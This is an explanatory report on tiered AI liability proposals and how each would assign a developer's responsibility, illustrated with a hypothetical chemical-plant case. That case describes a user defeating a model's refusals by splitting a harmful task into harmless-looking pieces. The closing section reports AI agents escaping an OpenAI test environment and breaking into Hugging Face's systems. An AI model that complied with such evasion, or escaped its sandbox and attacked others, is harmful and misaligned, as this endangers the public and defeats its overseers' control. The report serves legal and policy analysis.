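# Tiered liability for AI models: how proposed laws tie a developer's legal responsibility to a model's level of concern

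## The legal rules that the proposals combine

Tiered liability is a scheme for deciding when the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must pay for harm that the model helps to cause. A legislature sorts models into tiers, or concern levels, by how much damage they could do, and makes the developer's responsibility stricter as the tier rises. In the lowest tier, an injured person must prove that the developer was careless. In the highest tier, the developer must pay even if it was careful, it may have to cover other companies' shares of the loss, and its executives may be sued or prosecuted. Nearly all parts of the scheme are old, and most come from tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, as Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The proposals often add licensing,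 which requires a company to get official permission before it acts.

### A claim against a developer

Suppose a chemical plant dismisses a technician and forgets to cancel his login. He wants to halt production, so he asks an AI coding assistant for a program that will override the plant's safety controls. A small software company built the assistant by further training a large developer's general-purpose model. The developer had trained the model to refuse such requests, but the technician splits the job into harmless-looking pieces and the model completes them. A tank ruptures, and the gas kills 20 people in the neighbouring town and seriously injures 600. The technician has too little money to be worth suing, so the residents sue the developer.

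The residents would probably start with negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, regards it as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The residents need no AI statute to bring the claim because, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, tort liability applies by default unless a law removes it. They do have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

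Duty is easy to establish here. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people's bodies or property, and that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The residents are therefore owed a duty even though they never used the model or signed a contract. The duty covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. A café that the gas never reached, but that lost a month's trade while the road was closed, would probably have no claim. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, who can recover from nobody under present negligence doctrine.

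To show breach, the residents must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. They might show, for example, that it never tested whether users could get round the model's refusals by splitting up a task, although its competitors ran that test. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and they may treat the violation of a safety statute as conclusive. A judge decides what the duty is, and a jury normally decides whether the developer breached it. The evidence is hard to get because most of it is in the developer's own test results and internal messages. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the practices of frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, as often highly opaque.

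Causation has two parts. The residents must show that the accident would not have happened without the developer's lapse, which is hard to show if the technician could have written the program himself in a week. They must also overcome the fact that the technician, not the developer, attacked the plant. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that modern courts tend to let a third party's misuse cut off liability only where the defendant could not have foreseen it. Public warnings about AI misuse, many of them from the developers, make that defence harder. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

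A pending case in a Florida federal court raises the same issue. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). When an AI agent causes harm on its own, a developer may instead say that the exact chain of events was too novel to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should reject that reasoning because it misplaces responsibility.

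Damage means a loss that has already happened. Deaths, injuries and ruined houses count, but fear of a future accident generally does not. If the residents prove all four elements, they receive compensatory damages, a sum meant to put them as close as money can to the position they would have been in without the harm.

### How the suit changes with the liability rule

A rebuttable presumption of negligence changes only one element. Once the residents prove the facts that trigger it, the court assumes that the developer was careless unless the developer proves otherwise. Courts already allow a milder inference of fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without the car's data. Ramakrishnan would extend the idea to AI models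 that plainly malfunction, for instance by behaving in ways their developer specifically meant to prevent. The jury could then find negligence without further evidence, and in a more aggressive version the developer would carry the burden of persuasion. The model in the plant case did what its developer had trained it to refuse, so the residents could at least argue that it malfunctioned.

Product liability focuses on the thing the developer supplied rather than on the developer's conduct. The residents would have to show that the model was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused their injuries. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe this kind of liability as a mix of standards, which is more accurate than the label lawyers often use, strict liability. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a flaw and explodes, the manufacturer pays even if its quality control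 was excellent. But a complaint about the design of every bottle often depends on whether a safer design was available at acceptable cost, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. The residents' complaint is closer to the design case, since the weakness they object to was not a flaw in one copy of the model.

People harmed by an AI model may be unable to bring a product liability claim in the United States, because courts there have not settled whether software is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) calls on state legislatures to end that uncertainty. In the European Union, a new directive makes claims over defective commercial AI software easier from December 2026. Even if the law treats software as a product, Ramakrishnan points out, product liability would exclude harm from a model that a company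 uses only internally, from a stolen model, and from many models that developers release free of charge.

Under strict liability, the residents don't have to prove breach. If they prove that the model caused their injuries, the developer must pay, even if its testing was the best in the industry. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from a neighbour's blasting. Courts reserve the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is.

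Under current law the residents would probably lose this argument. Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they are unlikely to add AI if they regard it as socially useful. Courts also tend not to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its possession, although a developer that runs the model on its own servers arguably still possesses it. Strict liability for the top tier therefore needs a statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would classify the development, training and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous.

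The table shows what happens in the plant case if the residents have proved everything except carelessness.

| Rule | Evidence proves carelessness | Evidence is silent | Evidence proves reasonable care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Developer pays | Developer does not pay | Developer does not pay |
| Rebuttable presumption of negligence | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer does not pay |
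| Product liability | Developer pays if the model was a defective product | Same test | Same test, though a design defect is harder to prove |
| Strict liability | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |

A presumption affects the verdict only where proof is missing. If lawyers can usually get the developer's records, and those records usually settle the question, moving from a negligence rule to a presumption changes few verdicts, though it may still make suits cheaper to bring.

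### Who pays, and how much

The developer may be one of several defendants. Suppose the loss is $3 billion and the court assigns half the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the software company and 20% to the plant. Under several-only liability, each pays only its own share, so if the software company is bankrupt, the residents cannot recover its $900 million share. Under joint and several liability, the residents can collect the full $3 billion from the developer, but their total recovery from all defendants cannot exceed their loss. The developer then has a right of contribution, which lets it recover what it paid beyond its own share from the other two, to the extent they can pay. American states differ on which rule they use.

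Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' loss, to punish or deter. A guest on the AXRP podcast explains that courts can currently award them only for malice or recklessness, and that the US Constitution limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

Personal liability means that an individual executive or director can face damages or criminal penalties. In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre includes it in his proposal for the most dangerous systems. An appendix to the same work limits it to gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

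### Licensing

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. In the plant case, an agency could have refused to permit the model's release until the developer showed that users could not defeat its refusals by splitting up a task. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for deploying frontier models, and possibly for developing them, alongside a supervisory authority that could penalise companies that break safety standards.

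The obligation holds whether or not anyone gets hurt. A developer that released its model without a licence would be breaking the law even if the technician had kept his job and the tank had never ruptured, and the agency could act against it the same day. The townspeople could do very little before any harm occurred. Courts can sometimes order a halt to a dangerous activity, but lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* caution against expecting such suits to stop AI development before a disaster.

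The drawback of acting early is that somebody in government must decide in advance what counts as safe enough. Weil told AXRP that nobody yet knows this, and that liability has the advantage of leaving the problem to the companies, which have most of the expertise. Permits and liability also affect each other. If a developer ignores its permit conditions, the residents have good evidence of breach. Meeting the conditions gives the developer some evidence of reasonable care but no immunity, unless the legislature provides otherwise.

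### Why liability might vary by tier

A concern level is a legal class assigned to an AI model according to the harm it could do. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a bill that uses these levels, and thezvi's *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, quotes the definitions. A low-concern system has no capabilities likely to pose major security risks. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring such a capability. A high-concern system already has at least one, or is so near the frontier of AI development that nobody fully understands its dangers. Because applying these definitions requires judgement, the bill also sets an initial numerical threshold, which classes a system as low-concern if its final training run used fewer than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit bills use to measure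 computation. A bill can use concern levels to determine who needs a permit, who faces stricter liability, or both.

Negligence law already requires more care when the danger is greater. A jury will expect more testing of a model that could disable a power grid than of one that corrects spelling. California's legislature took the same view in the findings of its 2025 law on frontier AI, which Ramakrishnan quotes, where it wrote of due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". So the fact that some models can do far more harm than others is, on its own, a weak reason for grading liability. Supporters of changing the rule need to identify something that a standard of care that rises with the danger cannot do.

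One possible reason for strict liability is the risk that remains even when a developer takes reasonable care. A negligence rule gives the developer reason to adopt good testing and filters if they would have made the plant accident nearly impossible. But if a serious chance of disaster remains after every reasonable precaution, the town bears that part of the loss. The Future of Life Institute makes this argument in its bill's findings, where it compares frontier AI to other activities that reasonable care cannot make safe. The case for a strict top tier depends heavily on how much risk remains, which the findings do not estimate.

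The other possible reason is the difficulty of proof. The Future of Life Institute writes in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic and expects that where a model has behaved outrageously, the people it injured will find enough evidence to reach a jury. He worries more that the cost and uncertainty of the search will lower settlements and keep some people from suing. On either view, the difficulty of proof supports a presumption directly and strict liability only indirectly. It doesn't obviously support tiers either, since the records of a company with a modest model are just as hidden from outsiders.

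Reserving strict liability for the top tier limits the risk that developers will withhold useful models. AI models can benefit many people who never pay the developer, and a developer that is liable for every harm but not paid for every benefit may hold back models that would do more good than harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this risk is greater under strict liability than under negligence. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human also uses the difference between tiers to encourage safer designs. It would apply the highest liability to systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and let developers return to ordinary fault-based liability by building systems that lack one of those properties.

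Whether tiered liability is worth enacting depends on two questions. The first is whether each step up, from negligence to a presumption, then to strict liability, and then to shared and personal liability, does what its supporters promise. The second is whether liability can replace licensing or only reinforce it.

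## What each proposal would impose at each tier

Few proposals use tiers to set both permit requirements and liability. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill has the most elaborate set of concern levels, but they mainly determine who needs a permit. The Future of Life Institute's documents have the clearest examples of tiers that change the liability rule.

### Four concern levels and the permits attached to them

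The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* is model legislation, a complete draft that members of Congress can copy or adapt. The center, a nonpartisan research group in Washington, posted the draft in March 2024 and announced it in April. It matched the bill to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI, but noted that it did not agree with everything in that plan.

The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. According to thezvi's reading, the developer of a low-concern system has no duties. A system at or above the initial threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is medium-concern unless it meets the criteria for a higher level. Its developer must register the training plan in advance, including the system's purpose, the maximum computation and the place of training, and must then test the system every month. If the system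 scores 80% on any listed benchmark (a standard test of ability), the developer must report this and stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern.

A high-concern system needs four permits, one each for the hardware, training, possession of the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and deployment. Each permit covers one system or one collection of hardware. A developer must apply again to add a feature it did not declare or to offer the model to a substantially different group of users. Three randomly chosen officials judge each application within 60 days and can attach conditions such as outside audits. Makers of specialised tools, such as those for fraud detection or weather forecasting, can use a form of less than two pages.

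The proposal leaves most of the level above that, extremely high concern, to the agency, which would have 12 months to define it and 30 months to write its deployment rules. The agency would have to consider, among other things, whether anyone has proved mathematically that the system is aligned and whether the system is inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself. thezvi expects the answers to be no for almost any system powerful enough to qualify, which would make this level a ban until safety methods improve.

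He reaches a similar conclusion about high-concern models whose developers publish the weights. The deployment criteria include plans for tracing the model's use, monitoring it and shutting it down, and a developer can do none of these once other people have copies. The bill still requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic decisions either way.

### Whether liability rises with the concern level

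Section 14 of the bill covers civil liability. According to thezvi, it places a duty of care on AI developers, lets private parties and public authorities sue, and provides for strict liability, joint and several liability and punitive damages, with an exception for bona fide error. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that it released the model openly or that the model's misalignment was unforeseeable. thezvi supports most of the bill but suspects this section goes too far.

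His account describes one set of rules for AI developers and mentions no lighter version for medium-concern systems or heavier one for the levels above. The Center for AI Policy's announcement lists only civil and criminal liability for "non-compliance or misuse of AI systems". *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, which outlines the organisation's original plans, proposed strict liability for severe harms, so liability would depend on the severity of the harm rather than the class of the model. The 2024 bill is therefore good evidence for tiered permits, but these descriptions do not show that it tiers liability. Its criminal penalties do depend partly on the levels, because most of them punish breaches of the permit rules.

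The exception for bona fide error could matter more to a developer than its concern level. American debt-collection law has a defence of the same name, which protects a collector whose violation was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. If the bill uses the phrase the same way, a careful developer can avoid liability, and the rule is closer to a presumption of negligence than to strict liability. In the chemical plant case, the developer would argue that its refusal training was a reasonable procedure and that the gap the technician found was unintentional.

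### The 2025 bill draws a single line

In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a new draft bill, the *Responsible AI Act (RAIA)*. Its announcement (Center for AI Policy, 2025) does not mention concern levels and describes only one regulated class, the largest general-purpose AI systems. Developers are exempt if they spend less than $1 billion on training or make narrow AI with limited applications. Developers in the regulated class need a permit to deploy their systems. Independent private auditors must first confirm that the developer's safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, then reviews the audit and can require further safeguards.

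The new line is much higher than the old boundary between low and medium concern. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching the 2024 boundary of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.4 million. On those assumptions, a company could spend several hundred times that amount and still fall outside the 2025 bill.

The Center for AI Policy announced "a standard of care" and "clear liability frameworks". "Standard of care" is a term from negligence law, but the 2024 bill, as thezvi describes it, included both a duty of care and strict liability, so the phrase alone does not show that the organisation had abandoned strict liability. Whether or not it had, there is only one regulated class of developers.

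Neither bill is law. The Center for AI Policy concedes in its *Model Legislation*, an overview for legislators, that its 2025 draft is "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was then discussing. It also invites congressional offices to split off a small part of the bill, so a legislator could introduce the permits without the liability rules, or the reverse.

### A ladder made of liability rules

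The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) contains the clearest set of tiered liability rules. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators published a roadmap for AI policy that left most of the detail to committees. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, responded in June with policy recommendations. The committees could turn these into bills, but they don't include statutory wording.

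Under the recommendations, a developer would be strictly liable for a general-purpose system trained with more than about 10²⁵ FLOP, or for one of equivalent capability. Courts would presume negligence for systems trained with between about 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Domain-specific systems would stay under the law of their own field, so financial law would govern a program built only for financial prediction. The recommendations do not cover general-purpose systems below 10²³ FLOP, which would leave them under ordinary negligence law. Few well-known models used so little compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

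In the chemical plant case, the result could depend on the size of the training run:

- If the developer trained the model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it pays even if its testing was excellent.
- At 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it pays unless it proves that it took reasonable care.
- At 4 × 10²² FLOP, the residents must prove that it was careless.

The Future of Life Institute bases its case for strict liability on the test for an abnormally dangerous activity. It argues that reasonable care cannot remove the risk from the most advanced systems, because they behave in ways their developers did not anticipate. It compares them to nuclear power plants, where an accident is unlikely but would be extremely severe. It also argues that developing such systems is uncommon, because only a handful of companies can afford to train them. It justifies the presumption on the grounds that the developer knows what tests its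 system went through and is therefore best placed to prove that it was careful.

The recommendations would apply joint and several liability to all advanced general-purpose systems, whether the developer faces strict liability or a presumption, and to other AI systems unless existing law divides responsibility differently. They would also stop AI companies at every tier from using Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

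Licensing begins at about the same point as strict liability. A system would need an independent audit and a licence for distribution if it passed any one of several thresholds: 10²⁵ FLOP, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data, or a set score on a capability or risk test. The Future of Life Institute says its thresholds for the most advanced systems are generally combined sets like this one. It chose 10²⁵ FLOP to match the European Union's AI Act, and estimated that this threshold covered fewer than ten systems at the time.

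The alternative thresholds would have caught many more. Meta had released a small model, Llama 3 8B, in April 2024. It has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the computation threshold but more than seven times the token threshold. Read literally, the recommendations would require a licence for this model and might make Meta strictly liable for it. The Institute offers these numbers only as examples, so a drafter could easily choose others. But if meeting any one threshold is enough to put a model in the top tier, the tier will include every model that meets the loosest one.

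### Aguirre's two scales

The Future of Life Institute also published *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by its co-founder Anthony Aguirre. Appendix C of Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025) contains the liability rules, and Appendix D contains a separate scale of safety duties.

Appendix C applies strict, joint and several liability to anyone who trains or operates a system that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. A safe harbour, such as one for weak, narrow or passive systems, restores fault-based liability. Appendix C has no intermediate tier in which courts presume negligence.

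Appendix D has five tiers, and a system's tier depends mainly on how many of three properties it has in strong form. Strong autonomy means it can carry out long tasks or complex actions without significant human oversight. Strong generality means it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. Strong intelligence means it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in the second-lowest tier.

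A system with none of these properties is in RT-0, where developers have no duties. A system with one is in RT-1, where some uses may require a safety case, a documented argument that the system's risk stays below a stated level. A system with two is in RT-2, where the developer must register the training with a national authority and, before deployment, obtain approval of a safety case and independent audits. A system with all three is in RT-3, where an authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts, and the deployed system must meet further requirements, including a kill switch that nobody can remove. RT-4 covers models that exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation. Developers may not build or deploy these models until an international agreement lifts the limit.

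An RT-3 system, which has all three properties, is subject to strict liability under Appendix C and needs approval before training under Appendix D. If its developer removes one property, the system drops to RT-2 and fault-based liability applies instead. Safety duties increase from RT-0 to RT-2, but the liability rule stays the same.

They come apart over computation. Appendix C has a safe harbour for models that use little computation, with a limit at least ten times below the RT-4 caps. Suppose a legislature picks the highest limit this allows, 10²⁶ FLOP for training. A company then finds a more efficient method and uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a system that is strong in all three properties. If the system also runs slowly enough, the company has only fault-based liability, even though the system is in RT-3 and needed official approval before training. (The company could not get the same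 result by training a small model on a larger one's output, because Appendix A counts the larger model's training as well.)

A very large but narrow system has the opposite mismatch. Keep the Future Human applies its compute caps to any AI model, so a weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be illegal, even though its narrowness would qualify it for fault-based liability.

It is also unclear which RT-3 systems strict liability would cover. A developer can lawfully deploy an RT-3 system only with a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Under Appendix C, a developer is exempt from strict liability if an approved safety case shows that the expected harm is negligible. If regulators treat these as the same standard, every lawfully deployed RT-3 system is exempt, and strict liability applies only to developers that skipped approval or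 caused harm during training. If "negligible" is the tougher standard, strict liability also covers approved systems whose remaining risk the authorities consider tolerable. Appendix C leaves such definitions to later standards.

Aguirre seems to favour exempting approved systems from strict liability. In Keep the Future Human, he expects regulation to take years and says a legislature can enact higher liability sooner. Once regulation arrives, he writes, "abiding by regulation can become the safe harbor". Under that plan, strict liability for the top tier would be largely temporary.

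### A single strict tier on top of existing law

The Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act), dates from July 2026 and has one strict tier. For the tier to apply, the developer must have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure bracketed so that each state can change it. The model must also work across at least two areas of human cognitive activity, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI and Meta as examples of companies it has in mind.

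Strict liability under the bill depends on the harm as well as the model. It applies only to catastrophic harm, which includes serious injury to 500 or more people. The chemical plant accident qualifies because it injured 600. If the gas had injured 60 people and done little other damage, the same developer, with the same model and testing, would have been subject only to existing law.

Section 8 preserves all other claims under state law, including negligence and product liability, so residents who cannot use the new rule keep their existing claims. It also preserves the existing powers of state agencies. Where the new rule applies, frontier developers in the model's chain of development are jointly and severally liable.

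The bill contains no permit system. The state's attorney general can ask a court for an injunction or for civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm is to critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't make clear what counts as a violation, because its strict liability section makes developers pay for harm but prohibits no conduct.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, would add a step below the strict tier. It would establish that a frontier model is a product and that its developer is normally the manufacturer. An injured person could sue without a catastrophe having occurred, but would have to show that the model was defective. One factor the court would consider is whether the model's refusals were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to get round them, and the plant's neighbours complain that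 they were not.

The companion bill also requires developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If a developer cannot produce them, the court may assume that the missing records would have counted against it. This rule partly replaces the presumption of negligence in the 2024 recommendations, but it is weaker because the person who sues must still prove that the developer was careless if the developer has complete records.

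The companion product liability bill covers more companies than the ARCH Act. Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer must have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP *and* have a frontier model, while under the companion bill either is enough. The Future of Life Institute also sets a lower bar for frontier models in the companion bill, which counts any model that could cause death or serious injury if it operated without meaningful human control, even if it could not cause a catastrophe. A company with a capable model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore be covered by the companion bill but not by the ARCH Act. A state that passed both would apply existing law to ordinary AI, product liability to frontier models, and strict liability to catastrophes caused by the largest ones.

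Compared with the 2024 recommendations, the ARCH Act starts strict liability at ten times as much computation, limits it to catastrophes and has no licence requirement. The Center for AI Policy also simplified its scheme between 2024 and 2025, going from four levels to one regulated class. Both later drafts have fewer boundaries to define and defend, but more depends on the one that remains. Support for tiered liability in these documents is also narrow, because the 2024 recommendations, Aguirre's appendices and the ARCH Act all come from the same institute. They are better read as successive versions of one idea than as three independent proposals.

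### Europe considered tiered liability and dropped it

In October 2020, several years before these American drafts, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a tiered liability law, and attached a draft regulation. The draft would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. Operators of all other AI systems would face fault-based liability but would have to prove that they were not at fault, which is close to a rebuttable presumption of negligence.

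The Parliament defined operators more broadly than frontier developers, including both businesses that deployed a system and companies that defined its features and provided essential continuing support. The second group could include a developer that hosts its own model. An annex would have listed the high-risk systems and the critical sectors in which operators used them, without using training computation as a criterion.

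The draft regulation also capped total compensation for death and injury from one operation of a high-risk system at €2 million. If claims exceeded that amount, each victim's share would shrink in proportion. Had the chemical plant's neighbours sued under this regulation, their case would have been easier to win, but the 620 dead and injured people would have shared €2 million, or about €3,200 each. None of the American strict-liability proposals described here includes such a cap.

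In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that left out the Parliament's strict tier. The directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

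The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

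The directive has no tiers, but a system's legal class can still affect a case indirectly. A court can presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements, and the EU's AI Act imposes more of these on riskier systems. The EU now has graded safety duties and a largely uniform liability rule, much like the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill as thezvi describes it. The strict tier never took effect, so there is no European evidence of how developers would have responded to it.

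### The proposals compared

In the table, "existing law" means the liability rules that would apply if the proposal did not exist.

| Proposal | Tier | Trigger | Liability rule | Permit duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act, 2024 | Low concern | Initially below 10²⁴ FLOP | Section 14: strict, joint and several, with an exception for bona fide error; summaries describe no variation by level | None |
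| | Medium concern | At least 10²⁴ FLOP and no higher criterion met | Same section | None, but registration and monthly tests |
| | High concern | A dangerous capability, or at or very near the frontier | Same section | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| | Extremely high concern | Agency to define | Same section | Agency to write the deployment rules |
| Responsible AI Act, 2025 | One regulated class | Largest general-purpose systems; exempts training spending below $1 billion | A standard of care; summaries give no further detail | Deployment permit after a private audit |
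| Senate recommendations, 2024 | Domain-specific | Built for one field | Law of that field | Rules of that field |
| | Smaller general-purpose | Below about 10²³ FLOP | Existing law | None specified |
| | Advanced | About 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Rebuttable presumption of negligence | Lighter oversight, unless another licensing threshold applies |
| | Most advanced | Above about 10²⁵ FLOP, or equivalent capability | Strict | Audit and licence |
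| Aguirre's appendices, 2025 | RT-0 | None of the three properties | Fault-based | None |
| | RT-1 | One property | Fault-based | Possibly a safety case before deployment |
| | RT-2 | Two properties | Fault-based | Registration of training; approved safety case and audits before deployment |
| | RT-3 | All three properties | Strict, unless a safe harbour applies | Approval before training and before deployment |
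| | RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Strict if the system has all three properties and no safe harbour | Prohibited |
| ARCH Act, 2026 | One strict tier | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, a dangerous capability and catastrophic harm | Strict, added to existing law | None |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act, 2026 | Frontier models | Broad ability and the capacity to cause death or serious harm | Liability for defects, added to existing law | None |
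| European Parliament draft, 2020 | High-risk | On a list in an annex | Strict, with capped compensation | None in the draft |
| | Other AI systems | Not on the list | Fault-based; operator must disprove fault | None in the draft |

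## How a model's tier is settled in a lawsuit

Under a tiered law, a court must know a model's tier before it can choose a liability rule. Plaintiffs who can't prove that the developer was careless can win only if the model's tier makes the developer liable without that proof. A legislature can have an agency classify models before any harm occurs, let the court that hears the suit decide the tier, or apply the stricter rule whenever the harm is large enough.

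A tiered liability law also has to specify who loses if the evidence doesn't settle a model's tier. In an American civil suit, the person suing normally has to prove the facts a rule requires, and the defendant has to prove any exception. Drafters can therefore shift the burden of proof by rewording the rule. If strict liability applies to autonomous systems, the person suing must prove that the model was autonomous, but if it applies to every system except passive ones, the developer must prove that its model was passive.

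| Who or what settles the tier | When | Main evidence | If the evidence is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency or accredited auditor | Before harm | The developer's tests and computation records | The developer gets no exemption |
| Court | After harm | The same records, plus the accident itself | Depends on how the law words the test |
| Size of the harm | After harm | Counts of deaths, injuries and damage | Existing law applies |

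### Approval before any harm

Aguirre's Appendix C makes strict liability the default for advanced systems and leaves it to the developer to claim an exemption. The *Appendixes* list five safe harbours, and a system needs only one:

- It is weak, which means roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- It is passive, so that even after modest modification it can do very little without direct human involvement.
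- Its developer used less computation than a set limit.
- It is safe, because of a proof or because a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that answers questions but can't run programs or send messages. The company writes a safety case arguing that the model is passive, and an agency or an auditor accredited by the agency approves it. If the model later contributes to an accident, the company presents the approval in court, and the injured people must prove fault in the usual way. The phrase about modest modification makes it hard for the company to show that the model is passive. A customer can often connect a chat model to other software in an afternoon, so a model that only talks today may not count as passive.

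The computation safe harbour is much easier to claim because nobody has to judge what the model can do. The developer supplies credible estimates of total training computation and of the highest rate at which the model will run.

Appendix C does not specify what happens if the auditor was wrong. If the approval still binds the court, injured people bear the losses from the auditor's mistake. If the court can ignore the approval, the developer has gained little by applying for it. A legislature could compromise by making the approval binding unless the developer withheld or misstated test results.

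### Classification by a court

Some developers will never apply for the safe harbour. According to Appendix C, consortia of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies, are expected to develop standards for how courts should interpret liability in these cases. The standards could impose strict liability on a developer that didn't apply, even if its system used little computation, or they could let the developer prove in court that its system qualified all along. The first option gives developers a strong reason to apply early. The second is more lenient toward a small company that didn't know it had to apply, but it also lets a large company wait until after an accident to claim the safe harbour.

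A court that classifies a model after an accident can use the accident itself as evidence, which an agency classifying the model beforehand can't do. If the model spent two days breaking into another company's servers, its developer will struggle to show that it was weak or passive. Classifying the model afterward helps injured people who can't get the developer's records, but it is harder on the developer, which had to choose its precautions without knowing which rule would apply. The developer's own tests, run in good faith, may also have suggested that the model was weak or passive.

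### Harm as the trigger

The ARCH Act avoids some of this argument by measuring the harm a model causes. Its strict rule applies if a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The text from the Future of Life Institute counts deaths and injuries either in a single event or across all of one developer's models over any 12 months, and it also adds up property damage over 12 months.

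People who sue under the Act would still have to prove that the developer carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the model was broad enough and capable of a catastrophe. In the plant case, the residents would have to prove that the model caused at least 500 of the 600 injuries, which would also show that it was capable of a catastrophe. Even a resident who sued alone would need evidence about hundreds of other people's injuries, as well as evidence of the developer's training runs.

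### The Hugging Face intrusion under each design

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that about 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of which took part in the attack. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mostly responsible. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

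If Aguirre's rules had been in force, OpenAI would probably have been strictly liable. A system that can break into another company's network without supervision is hard to describe as weak or passive, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, is a general-purpose model. Not having released the system publicly would not have helped OpenAI, because Appendix C covers training and operating a system.

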